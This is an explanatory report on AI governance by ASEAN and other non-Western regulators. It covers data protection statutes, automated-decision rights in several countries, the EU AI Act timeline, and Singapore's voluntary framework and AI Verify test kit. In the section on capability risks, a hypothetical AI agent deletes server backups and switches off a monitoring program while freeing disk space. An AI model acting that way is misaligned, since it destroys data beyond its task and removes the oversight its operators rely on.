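# AI governance by ASEAN and other non-Western regulators

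## What ASEAN, data protection law and frontier AI are

AI governance is the set of laws, official guidance, tests and institutions through which public bodies try to steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Governments in Southeast Asia, and in much of the rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America, began by applying their existing data protection laws, which govern how organisations may collect, use, store and transfer information about identifiable people. They also published voluntary guidance, which carries no penalty for those who ignore it. Since 2025 some of them have added binding AI statutes. However, a handful of companies in the United States and China make the most capable AI models, and it is far from clear that these rules can reach them.

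### ASEAN and how it decides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation with a secretariat in Jakarta. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded it in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia joined between 1984 and 1999, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh and newest member on 26 October 2025. ASEAN has no legislature. Its agreements bind governments, which must then carry them into their own law, whereas a European Union (EU) regulation directly binds companies in every EU country.

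Two articles of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* account for most of the limits on what ASEAN can impose on its members. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic principle for decisions, so one member can block a proposal or water it down. Article 2 commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs, which include how a government regulates its own companies. When members cannot agree, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of their heads of state or government, may choose another way of deciding. Serious breaches of the charter also go to the summit, where the offending government has a seat. The charter provides no scale of sanctions and no procedure for expelling a member.

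Angeles and Yusingco (2017), in *ASEAN Charter*, argue that consensus and non-interference, which critics have complained about for decades, explain why the association has lasted. Its members include an absolute monarchy in Brunei, constitutional monarchies in Cambodia, Malaysia and Thailand, and republics in Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines. Any binding rule would have had to suit all of them. Chadwick, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in ASEAN*, a policy brief from a training centre for the region's central banks, find the same trade-off in AI policy. Voluntary coordination produces agreement where enforceable rules would probably fail, and it lets less digitally advanced members phase in reforms. But without money and staff, principles such as those in ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI may never be put into practice.

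ASEAN can bind its members on trade. On 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation, ministers meeting in Manila signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. It is the bloc's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy and contains common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Even under this agreement, members that are ready can start an initiative and let the rest join later. ASEAN's charter already allowed this for economic commitments under a formula called "ASEAN Minus X", provided that all members agree to use it. After the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, listed early projects on payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but none on AI.

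Differences in wealth also make common rules harder to agree. BusinessWorld, using World Bank figures for 2024, reported national income per head of $74,750 in Singapore, $11,670 in Malaysia, $4,910 in Indonesia and $1,220 in Myanmar. Vietnam and the Philippines have since moved into the upper-middle-income group, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Under the charter, every member pays the same annual contribution to the secretariat, which presumably keeps the budget near what the poorest can afford.

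Regulatory capacity follows income only roughly. Chadwick and colleagues put Singapore first and describe Vietnam as an emerging leader. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines come next and are still writing or revising strategies, guidelines and draft laws, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have barely begun. According to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste did not even have a personal data protection law in operation as of February 2026. Only about a third of Timor-Leste's population used the internet in 2023.

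### "Non-Western" and "Global South"

"Non-Western regulators" is shorthand for authorities outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The ones that matter most for AI rules are ASEAN's members, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and a number of African governments. These governments do not share a common outlook, though the term suggests one. Japan belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies, and Brazil inherited its language and much of its legal tradition from Portugal.

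"Global South" is a narrower term that refers roughly to the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, but its boundaries are also unclear. The World Bank classes Japan and South Korea as high-income economies, which excludes them, but it puts Singapore and Brunei, both ASEAN members, in the same class. Indonesia is also hard to place. According to The Globalist, it belongs to BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies that presents itself as a voice for the Global South, and is negotiating to join the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Neither label helps much in predicting how a government will regulate.

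### The core of data protection law

Many of these governments have data protection laws. The laws differ in detail, but most have the same basic structure, best known from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. They cover personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a name, an identity number, a photograph of a face or a record of where someone's phone has been.

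An online lender that decides why and how to use its customers' data is a "controller", the party with most of the duties. A cloud company that stores the files on the lender's instructions is a "processor", which has fewer duties. Singapore's law uses the terms "organisation" and "data intermediary" for these roles. Before it uses any personal data, the lender needs a legal basis, a ground on which the law allows the use. Consent is the most familiar. Others include the need to perform a contract and, in many countries though not all, "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data for its own reasonable interest unless the person's rights outweigh it.

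Data protection law also limits what personal data can be used for. A lender that collects payslips to assess a loan application cannot simply reuse them for an unrelated purpose. For risky uses, many laws require an impact assessment, a written analysis done in advance that covers what the organisation plans to do with the data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce the risk. Data can typically be sent abroad only if the destination offers comparable protection or the recipient accepts protective terms in a contract.

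Individuals usually have the right to ask the controller to show them their data and correct mistakes. Often they can also have data deleted or object to a particular use. Some laws add rights over automated decisions, which software makes about a person with little or no human involvement.

A supervising authority enforces data protection law by investigating complaints, issuing orders and imposing fines. When AI products arrived, these authorities were often the only regulators with both legal powers over data and some technical staff, so they took on AI as well. Singapore's privacy commission helped write the country's voluntary AI framework and its test kit, AI Verify. In Europe, privacy authorities have argued that they should enforce AI law too. Fulcrum doubts that this would work well across Southeast Asia, because the authorities there differ so much in strength, and considers Singapore,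 Malaysia and Thailand the best placed to try it.

### Where the law meets an AI system

Now suppose the lender buys access to a large language model, software that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text. It uses the model to run a chatbot and to recommend which applicants should get a loan. The company that built the model is the developer, and the lender is the deployer. Personal data enters this system at several points, and how strongly the law applies varies between them.

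The first stage is training, for which the developer gathers material from the web and other collections, including names, old forum posts, court reports and captioned photographs. Collecting and copying this material is a use of personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so developers tend to rely on legitimate interest, or on exemptions that some countries grant for information that is already public. Southeast Asian authorities have difficulty enforcing these rules because the developer probably did this work in another country, perhaps years earlier, and may have no local office to contact.

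Fine-tuning is a shorter, second round of training that adapts a model to a task. If the lender fine-tunes the model on ten years of its own loan files, the lender is the controller and the purpose rule applies directly, because customers supplied their payslips to get loans and nobody told them the payslips would be used to train a model.

Prompts, the messages that users type, add new personal data. A customer explaining a missed payment may mention an illness, or the salary of a spouse who has never dealt with the lender. If the model runs on servers abroad, each message also transfers data abroad. If the developer keeps the messages to train its next model, it takes on a controller's duties because it is using the data for its own purpose.

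Outputs raise a separate problem because a model can repeat a personal detail memorised in training or produce a false one, such as a criminal record that a person does not have. The right to correction is hard to apply because a model stores what it learned across billions of numerical settings, called weights. The developer can block certain answers or retrain the model, but cannot look up one person's entry and fix it. Lawyers and regulators still disagree about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. If it does, rights to access and deletion apply to the model, and limits on sending it across borders may too.

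Data protection law works best when applied to decisions about individuals. If a lender refuses a loan on a model's recommendation, an identifiable person has suffered a concrete loss and a local company has to answer for it. Depending on the country, the applicant may be able to demand an explanation or a human review.

### Risks that need no personal data

All of these are privacy risks, which come from what an organisation does with information about people. Capability risks come from what an AI system can do, regardless of whose data it learned from, and need not involve personal data. For example, a model might help a criminal find a flaw in a power company's software and write the code to exploit it. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools with little supervision, might be told to free up space on a server and respond by deleting the backups or switching off a monitoring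 program that was slowing it down.

Data protection law can still apply after an attack, but it tends to hold the wrong party responsible. If the attackers steal the power company's customer records, the company must usually report the breach and answer for its security, while the developer whose model wrote the attack code owes those customers nothing under the same statute. Reducing the risk at its source requires testing models for dangerous abilities before release, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses), protecting the weights from theft, reporting incidents, and perhaps a power to delay a release. Few privacy authorities have the staff or the mandate for any of this. Some systems raise both kinds of risk at once, such as an agent that reads its user's email.

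Capability risks are greatest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that counted as frontier eighteen months ago may now be an ordinary, cheap product. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers trail them by some months but lead in open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Open weights and low prices have won Chinese models users quickly. Their share of worldwide model use rose from 13 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 30 per cent at the end of that year, according to Fulcrum.

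None of the leading developers is based in Southeast Asia, so governments there deal with frontier models mainly as customers, and sometimes as customers of two rival powers. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that uses the prospect of higher tariffs to discourage preferential economic ties with countries that threaten essential American interests.

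### The EU AI Act as a point of comparison

Governments drafting AI legislation usually compare it with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. The Act is risk-based, meaning it sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots and synthetic media are subject to disclosure duties, and most other software has almost no duties under the Act. Our lender's loan recommendations would be high-risk because that category depends on how a system is used, not on how powerful the underlying model is.

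A separate part of the Act, the one that bears on frontier AI, deals with general-purpose models. Developers must document these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. As the law firm Cooley explains, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so a Singaporean firm with European customers has to comply whatever Singapore's own rules are.

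The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. The high-risk rules should have started in August 2026, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The European Commission therefore proposed more time. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the final approval of the delay to 29 June 2026, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

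| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; enforcement of the rules then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
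| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

According to Fulcrum, Southeast Asian governments have drawn on the EU's risk-based approach more than any other foreign model, though they have trimmed it to suit local conditions. Any government that adopted the high-risk category in 2025 or 2026 was adopting duties that companies in Europe did not yet have to meet, so it had no record of enforcement to learn from.

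## 2012 to 2023: data protection laws spread and begin to cover automated decisions

Data protection law is much older than the AI Act. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025. The total has grown by an average of 3.3 countries a year since 1973, and by 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, counted fewer, probably because their directory covers only comprehensive laws. Few legislators had AI in mind when they passed these laws, but several of the laws included a clause on automated decisions. In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, those clauses were in practice the first binding rules on AI.

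### How the statutes spread

Malaysia passed the first general data protection act in ASEAN in 2010, and Singapore and the Philippines followed in 2012. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act covers private organisations but not public agencies, and consent is its main legal basis. The Philippine act is closer to European law. It covers government bodies as well as companies, allows data processing on several grounds besides consent, including legitimate interest, and gives people the right to see, correct and block their data and to claim compensation.

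ASEAN's telecommunications and IT ministers adopted the *Framework on Personal Data Protection* in Brunei on 25 November 2016. It contains principles on consent, accuracy, security, access, transfers abroad, retention and accountability. The framework only records the members' intentions and creates no financial commitments or obligations under domestic or international law. A member may exempt any sector or government activity, delay applying the principles by informing the others in writing, or withdraw on six months' notice.

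Several of the principles follow the wording of Singapore's act, such as the rule that an organisation may use data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The preamble cites the privacy framework of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, but no European law, and the ASEAN framework does not address automated decisions. ASEAN later based the obligations in its model contractual clauses, which are template terms for businesses that send data across borders, on the framework, according to *Background on ASEAN DMF and MCCs* from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

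Countries passed data protection laws faster after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, that August. Thailand and Kenya followed in 2019, Indonesia in 2022, and Nigeria and India in 2023. Vietnam issued a government decree in April 2023 and put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of it. Its legislature passed a full law in June 2025. By then many governments were revising their first laws. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none.

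### What came from Europe

The GDPR's limits on sending data abroad give governments a commercial reason to pass similar laws if their companies handle European data. CEPA, a think tank that maps the spread of European rules, cites this as one motive and adds that many countries share Europe's concerns.

Domestic politics also influenced when countries passed these laws. In Kenya, people objected that Huduma Namba, a national registration exercise, put the data the government was collecting at risk. According to the Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage's *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, those objections sped up the law. Nigeria already had a data protection regulation from 2019, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*, the country needed a statute to fill the gaps, give its existing privacy bureau a legal foundation and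 meet a condition for rolling out a digital identity programme.

South Africa enacted its Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in 2013 after seven years of development, as Leipsig notes in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*. The EU adopted the GDPR only in April 2016, so the GDPR cannot be the origin of the oldest clauses on automated decisions. POPIA's clause, section 71, closely resembles one in the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which protected people against purely automated evaluation of their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Section 71 lists the same four items and adds location, health and personal preferences, which also appear in the European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR. It also has the directive's exception for cases where the person asked for a contract and got it.

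In the Philippines, the 2012 act gave people only a right to access information about automated processes that serve as the sole basis for a significant decision. Most of the protection comes from the *IRR of RA 10173*, the implementing rules that the National Privacy Commission issued in August 2016, four months after the EU adopted the GDPR. The rules require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that also appears in the GDPR.

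Kenya seems to have combined two models. The basic right follows article 22 of the GDPR, while the procedure, a written notice followed by a request for a new decision, closely matches the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018. Kenya applies that procedure to every significant decision that software makes alone, whereas Britain applied it only to those that a law required or authorised. Nigeria stayed closest to the GDPR but gave individuals more protection when a statute authorises an automated decision. The GDPR leaves the safeguards to that statute, while Nigeria requires the same safeguards as in any other case.

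Singapore and India created no right against automated decisions. Unlike the GDPR, India's act has no general ground of legitimate interest and relies on consent and a closed list of permitted uses. Thailand's act borrows more of the GDPR's structure but leaves out article 22, and none of the eleven rights in Vietnam's 2023 decree is specific to automated decisions.

### The clauses compared

Article 22 of the GDPR, the usual reference point, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The six countries below have versions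 of this right, all of which cover only decisions that software makes alone.

| Country and provision | Which decisions | Main exceptions | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, section 71 (2013) | Profiling with legal or substantial effects | Contract, with safeguards; a law or code of conduct with safeguards | A chance to make representations; information on the "underlying logic" |
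| Philippines, sections 34 and 48 of the rules (2016) | Legal effects, for the consent rule | The person's consent | Notice of the processing and its logic; a right to object |
| Brazil, article 20 (2018, amended 2019) | Any that affect the person's interests | None | A review; the criteria and procedures, except trade secrets |
| Kenya, section 35 (2019) | Legal or significant effects | Contract; law; consent | Written notice; reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated |
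| Indonesia, article 10 (2022) | Legal or significant effects | State interests such as defence, law enforcement and tax | An objection |
| Nigeria, section 37 (2023) | Legal or similarly significant effects | Contract; law; consent | Human intervention; a hearing for their view; a way to contest the decision |

In all six countries, the individual concerned can invoke the clause. South Africa's POPIA also protects companies, so a small firm denied credit by software can rely on section 71 too.

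Brazil's clause has the lowest threshold. It applies to any automated decision that affects a person's interests, including one that defines their "personal, professional, consumer and credit profile" (*LGPD Traduzida*, 2024, English translation). The LGPD does not prohibit such decisions, so it needs no exceptions, and a customer who consented to automated scoring can still demand a review.

When someone requests a review of an automated decision, Brazil does not guarantee that a human will do it. The 2018 text of its data protection law required human review, but a later amendment removed the requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed a paragraph that would have partly restored it. Critics argue that software reviewing software will repeat unfair and discriminatory decisions, while defenders say that compulsory human review would discourage digital businesses.

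Lopes, de Laurentiis and colleagues point out that the LGPD also set no clear criteria for putting article 20 into practice. According to Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (2025), Brazil's data protection authority was still working on these criteria in May 2025, when it published the results of a public consultation on AI and automated decisions.

### A refused loan in four countries

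Suppose our online lender lets its software decide loan applications without human involvement. The software refuses an application within seconds, and the applicant suspects that the lender has mixed up two people with the same name.

In Kenya the lender must tell the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone made the decision. As the text in Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* reads, this duty applies even if the lender successfully argues that automated scoring is necessary for entering into a loan contract, which would lift the prohibition on such decisions. The applicant can then send proof of identity and ask the lender to reconsider, or to make a new decision that does not rest on software alone. The lender must comply and report the outcome in writing within a "reasonable" time, but it may refuse the loan again.

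In South Africa, a loan applicant has something to contest only if the loan is refused. Under section 71 of LawLibrary's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA), the lender must let the applicant make representations and must explain enough of the software's logic to make that possible. The section doesn't require a human to make the decision. POPIA also grants no explicit right to an explanation, and *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* argues that this leaves people unsure how to contest a decision. If the lender ignores the applicant's request, anyone may complain to the Information Regulator, which can summon witnesses and search premises with a warrant, but may also decide to take no action.

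A Brazilian applicant refused a loan by an automated system can request a review and ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The lender may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the software for discrimination. The applicant can also complain to a consumer protection body or sue, alone or as part of a group, and the judge may shift the burden of proof to the lender.

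Indonesia offers the least certainty. The applicant can send the lender a written objection, but the law does not specify what the lender must do with it. In the law firm ABNR's translation, *Law of the Republic of Indonesia Number 27 of 2022* (2022), Article 10 and the article on compensation both leave the details to a government regulation. The lender does have duties before it starts using the software, because the law classes such decisions as high-risk processing. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has relied on that classification in a ruling about data protection officers. As written, the law also covers foreign companies whose processing has legal consequences in Indonesia, a wider reach than most such laws have, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Bill*.

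An applicant in Singapore or India has no right to a review of an automated decision. Both countries' data protection acts let applicants see and correct their data, and require organisations to take care that data is accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. These provisions would help an applicant who was mistaken for someone else, but not one whose accurate data a model scored unfairly. In 2024, Singapore added non-binding advisory guidelines on AI.

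Even in the other four countries, the lender can avoid most of these duties by having a loan officer review the software's recommendations. It is unclear whether a decision is still "solely" automated if the officer approves whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. That ruling does not bind Kenyan or Indonesian courts. The clauses also bind only the lender, not the company that built the model.

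### From passage to enforcement

Several governments took years to turn a statute into enforceable duties.

| Country | Passed | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | October 2012 | July 2014 |
| South Africa | November 2013 | July 2020, with a further year to comply |
| Brazil | August 2018 | September 2020; penalties from August 2021 |
| Thailand | May 2019 | June 2022 |
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2019 |
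| Indonesia | October 2022 | October 2024, after a two-year transition |
| Nigeria | June 2023 | June 2023 |
| India | August 2023 | May 2027, under rules of November 2025 |
| Vietnam (law) | June 2025 | January 2026 |

Enforcement can lag behind a law's start date. Kenya's act took effect within weeks, but the country had no data commissioner until November 2020. The Philippine act dates from 2012, but its implementing rules came four years later and gave organisations another year to register their systems. Pieri (2019) reported that Brazil's new authority should be operating by October 2019, but according to DataGuidance, the decree that set up its structure came only in August 2020 and depended on the appointment of a director. Indonesia's transition period ended in October 2024 without a dedicated agency or the regulation that article 10 needs. IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy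 law and DPA directory* lists Indonesia among the countries that have since introduced an agency.

Staffing rules can also limit an authority. The Philippine act requires most of the commission's secretariat to have served at least five years in a government agency that handles personal data, such as the tax bureau or the social security system. The rule brings in people who know how large databases work, but many of them come from bodies the commission supervises.

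The enforcement powers in these laws vary widely. Under the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*, the commission can fine a major company up to the greater of 10 million naira and 2 per cent of its annual gross revenue, order it to compensate victims, and make it account for its profits from the violation. Philippine law relies more on criminal penalties, such as one to three years in prison for processing personal information without consent or legal authority.

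Early fines were mostly small. In July 2023, Brazil's authority imposed its first fine, 14,400 reais (about $3,000), on a telemarketing company, and South Africa's regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand (about $270,000) after a security breach. That September, Kenya's commissioner fined a digital lender, Mulla Pride, 2.975 million shillings (about $20,000) for misusing people's contact details. None of these cases concerned an automated decision.

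Courts have sometimes done more than data protection authorities. In a case from 2020, according to Lawyers Hub, the Kenyan judge Jairus Ngaah quashed the government's decision to roll out its Huduma identity cards because it had not first carried out an impact assessment. The duty to assess risks in advance stopped a national programme, at least for a time, while the right to contest an automated decision has had much less visible effect. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner returned to that right in July 2026, devoting a section of its *AI Guidance Note* (2026) to it.

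## 2019 to 2023: Singapore's voluntary framework and its AI Verify test kit

When Singapore's officials turned to AI in 2018, they wrote advice for companies and then built software that companies could use to check their own AI systems. They did not add the missing right to a review of automated decisions.

### Why Singapore chose guidance

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), argued for "light-touch" governance in its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), because rules "laid down prematurely" might hinder or distort the technology. A month later, in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, Tan (2018) warned that strict data protection law could stifle innovation, but that silence from the regulator could leave the public distrustful and slow to adopt AI. Singapore saw a "viable middle ground"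 between the two.

The government also wanted to make Singapore an AI hub, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives*, a 2018 announcement from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presents the ethics work as support for that ambition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an outside analysis from 2023, adds that Singapore is small and will probably have to accept AI rules set by larger markets, so it had little to gain from inventing its own principles.

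Generative AI put pressure on Singapore's voluntary approach. In April 2023 He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked whether the rules then proposed in the EU and China had prompted a review. In its parliamentary reply, *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023), the Ministry of Communications and Information listed the voluntary tools and promised to keep the approach under review. In June, Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, told CNBC, "We are currently not looking at regulating AI" (*Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet*, 2023). The ministry gave a fuller explanation in July, in *Feasibility of Establishing Body to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), saying that companies use AI in too many sectors for a single set of rules and that the government cannot anticipate every risk.

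By November, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong was arguing that Singapore had to gain experience with AI before it could regulate the technology well (Goh 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience*). Lee conceded that his government, like most, knew no more about AI than the people in the industry. This is an argument for postponing a statute, but it leaves open how much experience would be enough.

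### Why the privacy regulator led the work

The PDPC's explanation was that Singapore's economy relies largely on services, so companies there would mostly use AI in systems that process personal data, and the regulator already supervised those systems.

There was also an institutional reason. The data protection act designates IMDA as the PDPC, and Tan was IMDA's chief executive and the PDPC's commissioner. IMDA both promotes and regulates the communications and media industries. This arrangement gave the privacy regulator technical staff and industry contacts, and it also meant the body writing the guidance had a stake in companies adopting AI.

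Companies had a formal part in the drafting through an advisory council on the ethical use of AI. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, as well as consumer advocates and local firms, according to Scoop's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data*. A separate roundtable of sector regulators was to agree on common principles, with each regulating its own sector "where necessary", according to slides published by the ASEAN Law Association (2019). The financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, had already issued its own AI principles for banks and insurers in November 2018.

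### The Model Framework

The PDPC released its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and a second edition (2020) at the same meeting a year later. The framework is for private companies that deploy AI at scale, not for firms whose ordinary office software happens to include an AI feature.

The framework has two guiding principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", meaning that their design and use should put people's safety and well-being first. The PDPC accepts that no company can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness. Most of the document describes practices for applying the principles in four areas.

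The first area is internal governance. A company decides who approves an AI system, who monitors it and who hears about problems, and it trains the staff who work with it. One example is Mastercard, which scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and security officers.

The second area is human involvement. With a "human in the loop", the software only recommends and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", a person supervises and can take control when something goes wrong. With a "human out of the loop", the software decides and nobody can override it. To choose among these, a company places its system on a grid of the severity and probability of possible harm. Grab, a ride-hailing company, allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute and a poor match rarely hurts anyone, so it leaves people out of the loop.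 The second edition added considerations such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a human could realistically step in. The general grid has no numbers and does not tie its four boxes to particular arrangements, so our online lender would have to decide for itself how severe a wrongly refused loan is.

The third area, operations management, covers data and models. A company should know where its data came from, check whether any groups are underrepresented in it, and test the model on data it was not trained on. The company should also be able to explain how the model reaches its results. The PDPC suggests that a plain comparison may help a customer more than technical detail. For example, a company could tell a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved with 15 per cent less debt. If a company cannot explain a model, it can at least document that the model gives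 the same answer to the same inputs.

In the last area, communication, companies should tell customers when they use AI and give them a way to ask questions and correct their data. If a fully automated decision could matter to a customer, the PDPC considers it reasonable to offer a human review. Such a review is at least as much as Kenya's law gives a refused borrower, but a Singaporean applicant cannot enforce it.

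The framework deals mainly with decisions about customers. It expressly excludes the risk that a cyberattack could bring down an organisation that depends on AI, and it leaves the question of AI "falling into hands of wrong people" to other forums. The minister's foreword to the 2020 edition mentions GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, as a sign of how fast the field was moving, but the framework's advice is about software that scores, sorts and recommends.

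The second edition came with a self-assessment guide, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). The PDPC and IMDA wrote it with the Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed. The guide consists of questions, each with suggested practices beside it. The questions cover, for example, whether the company has defined a clear purpose for the AI system, whether it has assessed the impact on the people affected, and whether staff know whom to tell when they spot a risk. The guide discourages companies from trying to adopt every practice, since many will not apply to them, and a company has no duty to show its answers to anyone.

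### AI Verify: the questions

Customers and business partners find it hard to trust answers to a questionnaire, so the PDPC's next project was meant to produce evidence. *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), its design paper, breaks each ethical principle into "testable criteria". Each criterion has a process for checking it, a metric (a statistic or simply the existence of a document), and a threshold, the value that counts as acceptable. The PDPC admitted that for AI such thresholds "often do not exist".

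Singapore launched AI Verify in Davos on 25 May 2022 as a pilot. It consists of a testing framework, which is a long checklist, and a software toolkit, which runs technical tests and assembles a report. The pilot covered eight principles. By June 2023 there were eleven, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a mock report on an invented company's credit-risk model, contains 85 process checks spread across them:

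| Principle | Checks | Example of what the company must show | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | A privacy policy that covers the AI system | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Reasons for choosing a model that is harder to explain | Yes |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | 15 | Records of each version of the model | No |
| Safety | 9 | An assessment of the risks of this particular use | No |
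| Security | 14 | A security risk assessment at the start of development | No |
| Robustness | 7 | A review of what could make the system inaccurate | Yes |
| Fairness | 10 | A strategy for choosing fairness measures | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | Records of where the data came from | No |
| Accountability | 8 | Clear roles and responsibilities for AI | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | A review before a model goes into use | No |
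| Inclusive growth and well-being | 1 | Attention to effects on society and the environment | No |

For each check, the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. A "yes" means the company has a document to prove it. For example, one check covers whether the company tells users which factors led to a decision, and the evidence would be the messages it sends them. In the mock report, the company answers yes 32 times, no 29 times and not applicable 24 times. A "no" does not count as a failure. The text beside it describes the risk, and it is up to the company to consider whether the risk is acceptable.

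### AI Verify: the technical tests

The toolkit handles supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. These models may sort cases into two classes (such as whether or not a borrower will default) or several, or predict a number such as a house price. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the toolkit works with images and most tabular data. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says it does not cover generative AI or large language models. ChatGPT came out six months after the toolkit's launch, which made this a serious gap by 2023. Singapore later built a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for testing chatbots.

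The company runs the toolkit on its own computers. It supplies the model, a set of test cases and, for the fairness test, the true outcome of each case. Most of the testing code comes from existing open-source libraries, which the toolkit packages together.

The explainability test uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. The toolkit then ranks the inputs by the combined size of their effects across all the test cases. In the mock report, the eight inputs are loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, prior count and loan interest. The advice beside the chart covers only whether to disclose the inputs to customers or group them into broader categories, and doesn't address why a lender would use race and gender in a credit model.

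To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test data to try to change the model's predictions, then measures accuracy again. The mock model's accuracy fell from 50 per cent on the original data to 26 per cent on the altered data. The recommendation is to look for ways to make the model more robust, such as adding noise to its training data. There is no comment on the original 50 per cent, which is the accuracy a lender could expect from guessing at random on a yes-or-no question.

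The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups. The company names the sensitive feature, such as gender, and the benefit at stake, such as a loan. It then answers questions in a decision tree that leads to a suitable measure. The AI Verify Foundation documents eight measures in the toolkit, all based on error rates. According to its guide to the decision tree, companies have to choose because there are more than 20 ways of measuring fairness and no model can satisfy them all.

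The toolkit combines the checklist answers and test results into a summary report. The mock report is 71 pages long. Its overview lists "3 / 3" technical tests as successfully run, which means only that the software finished all three, including the robustness test in which accuracy fell by almost half. A hurried reader could mistake "3 / 3" for a perfect score.

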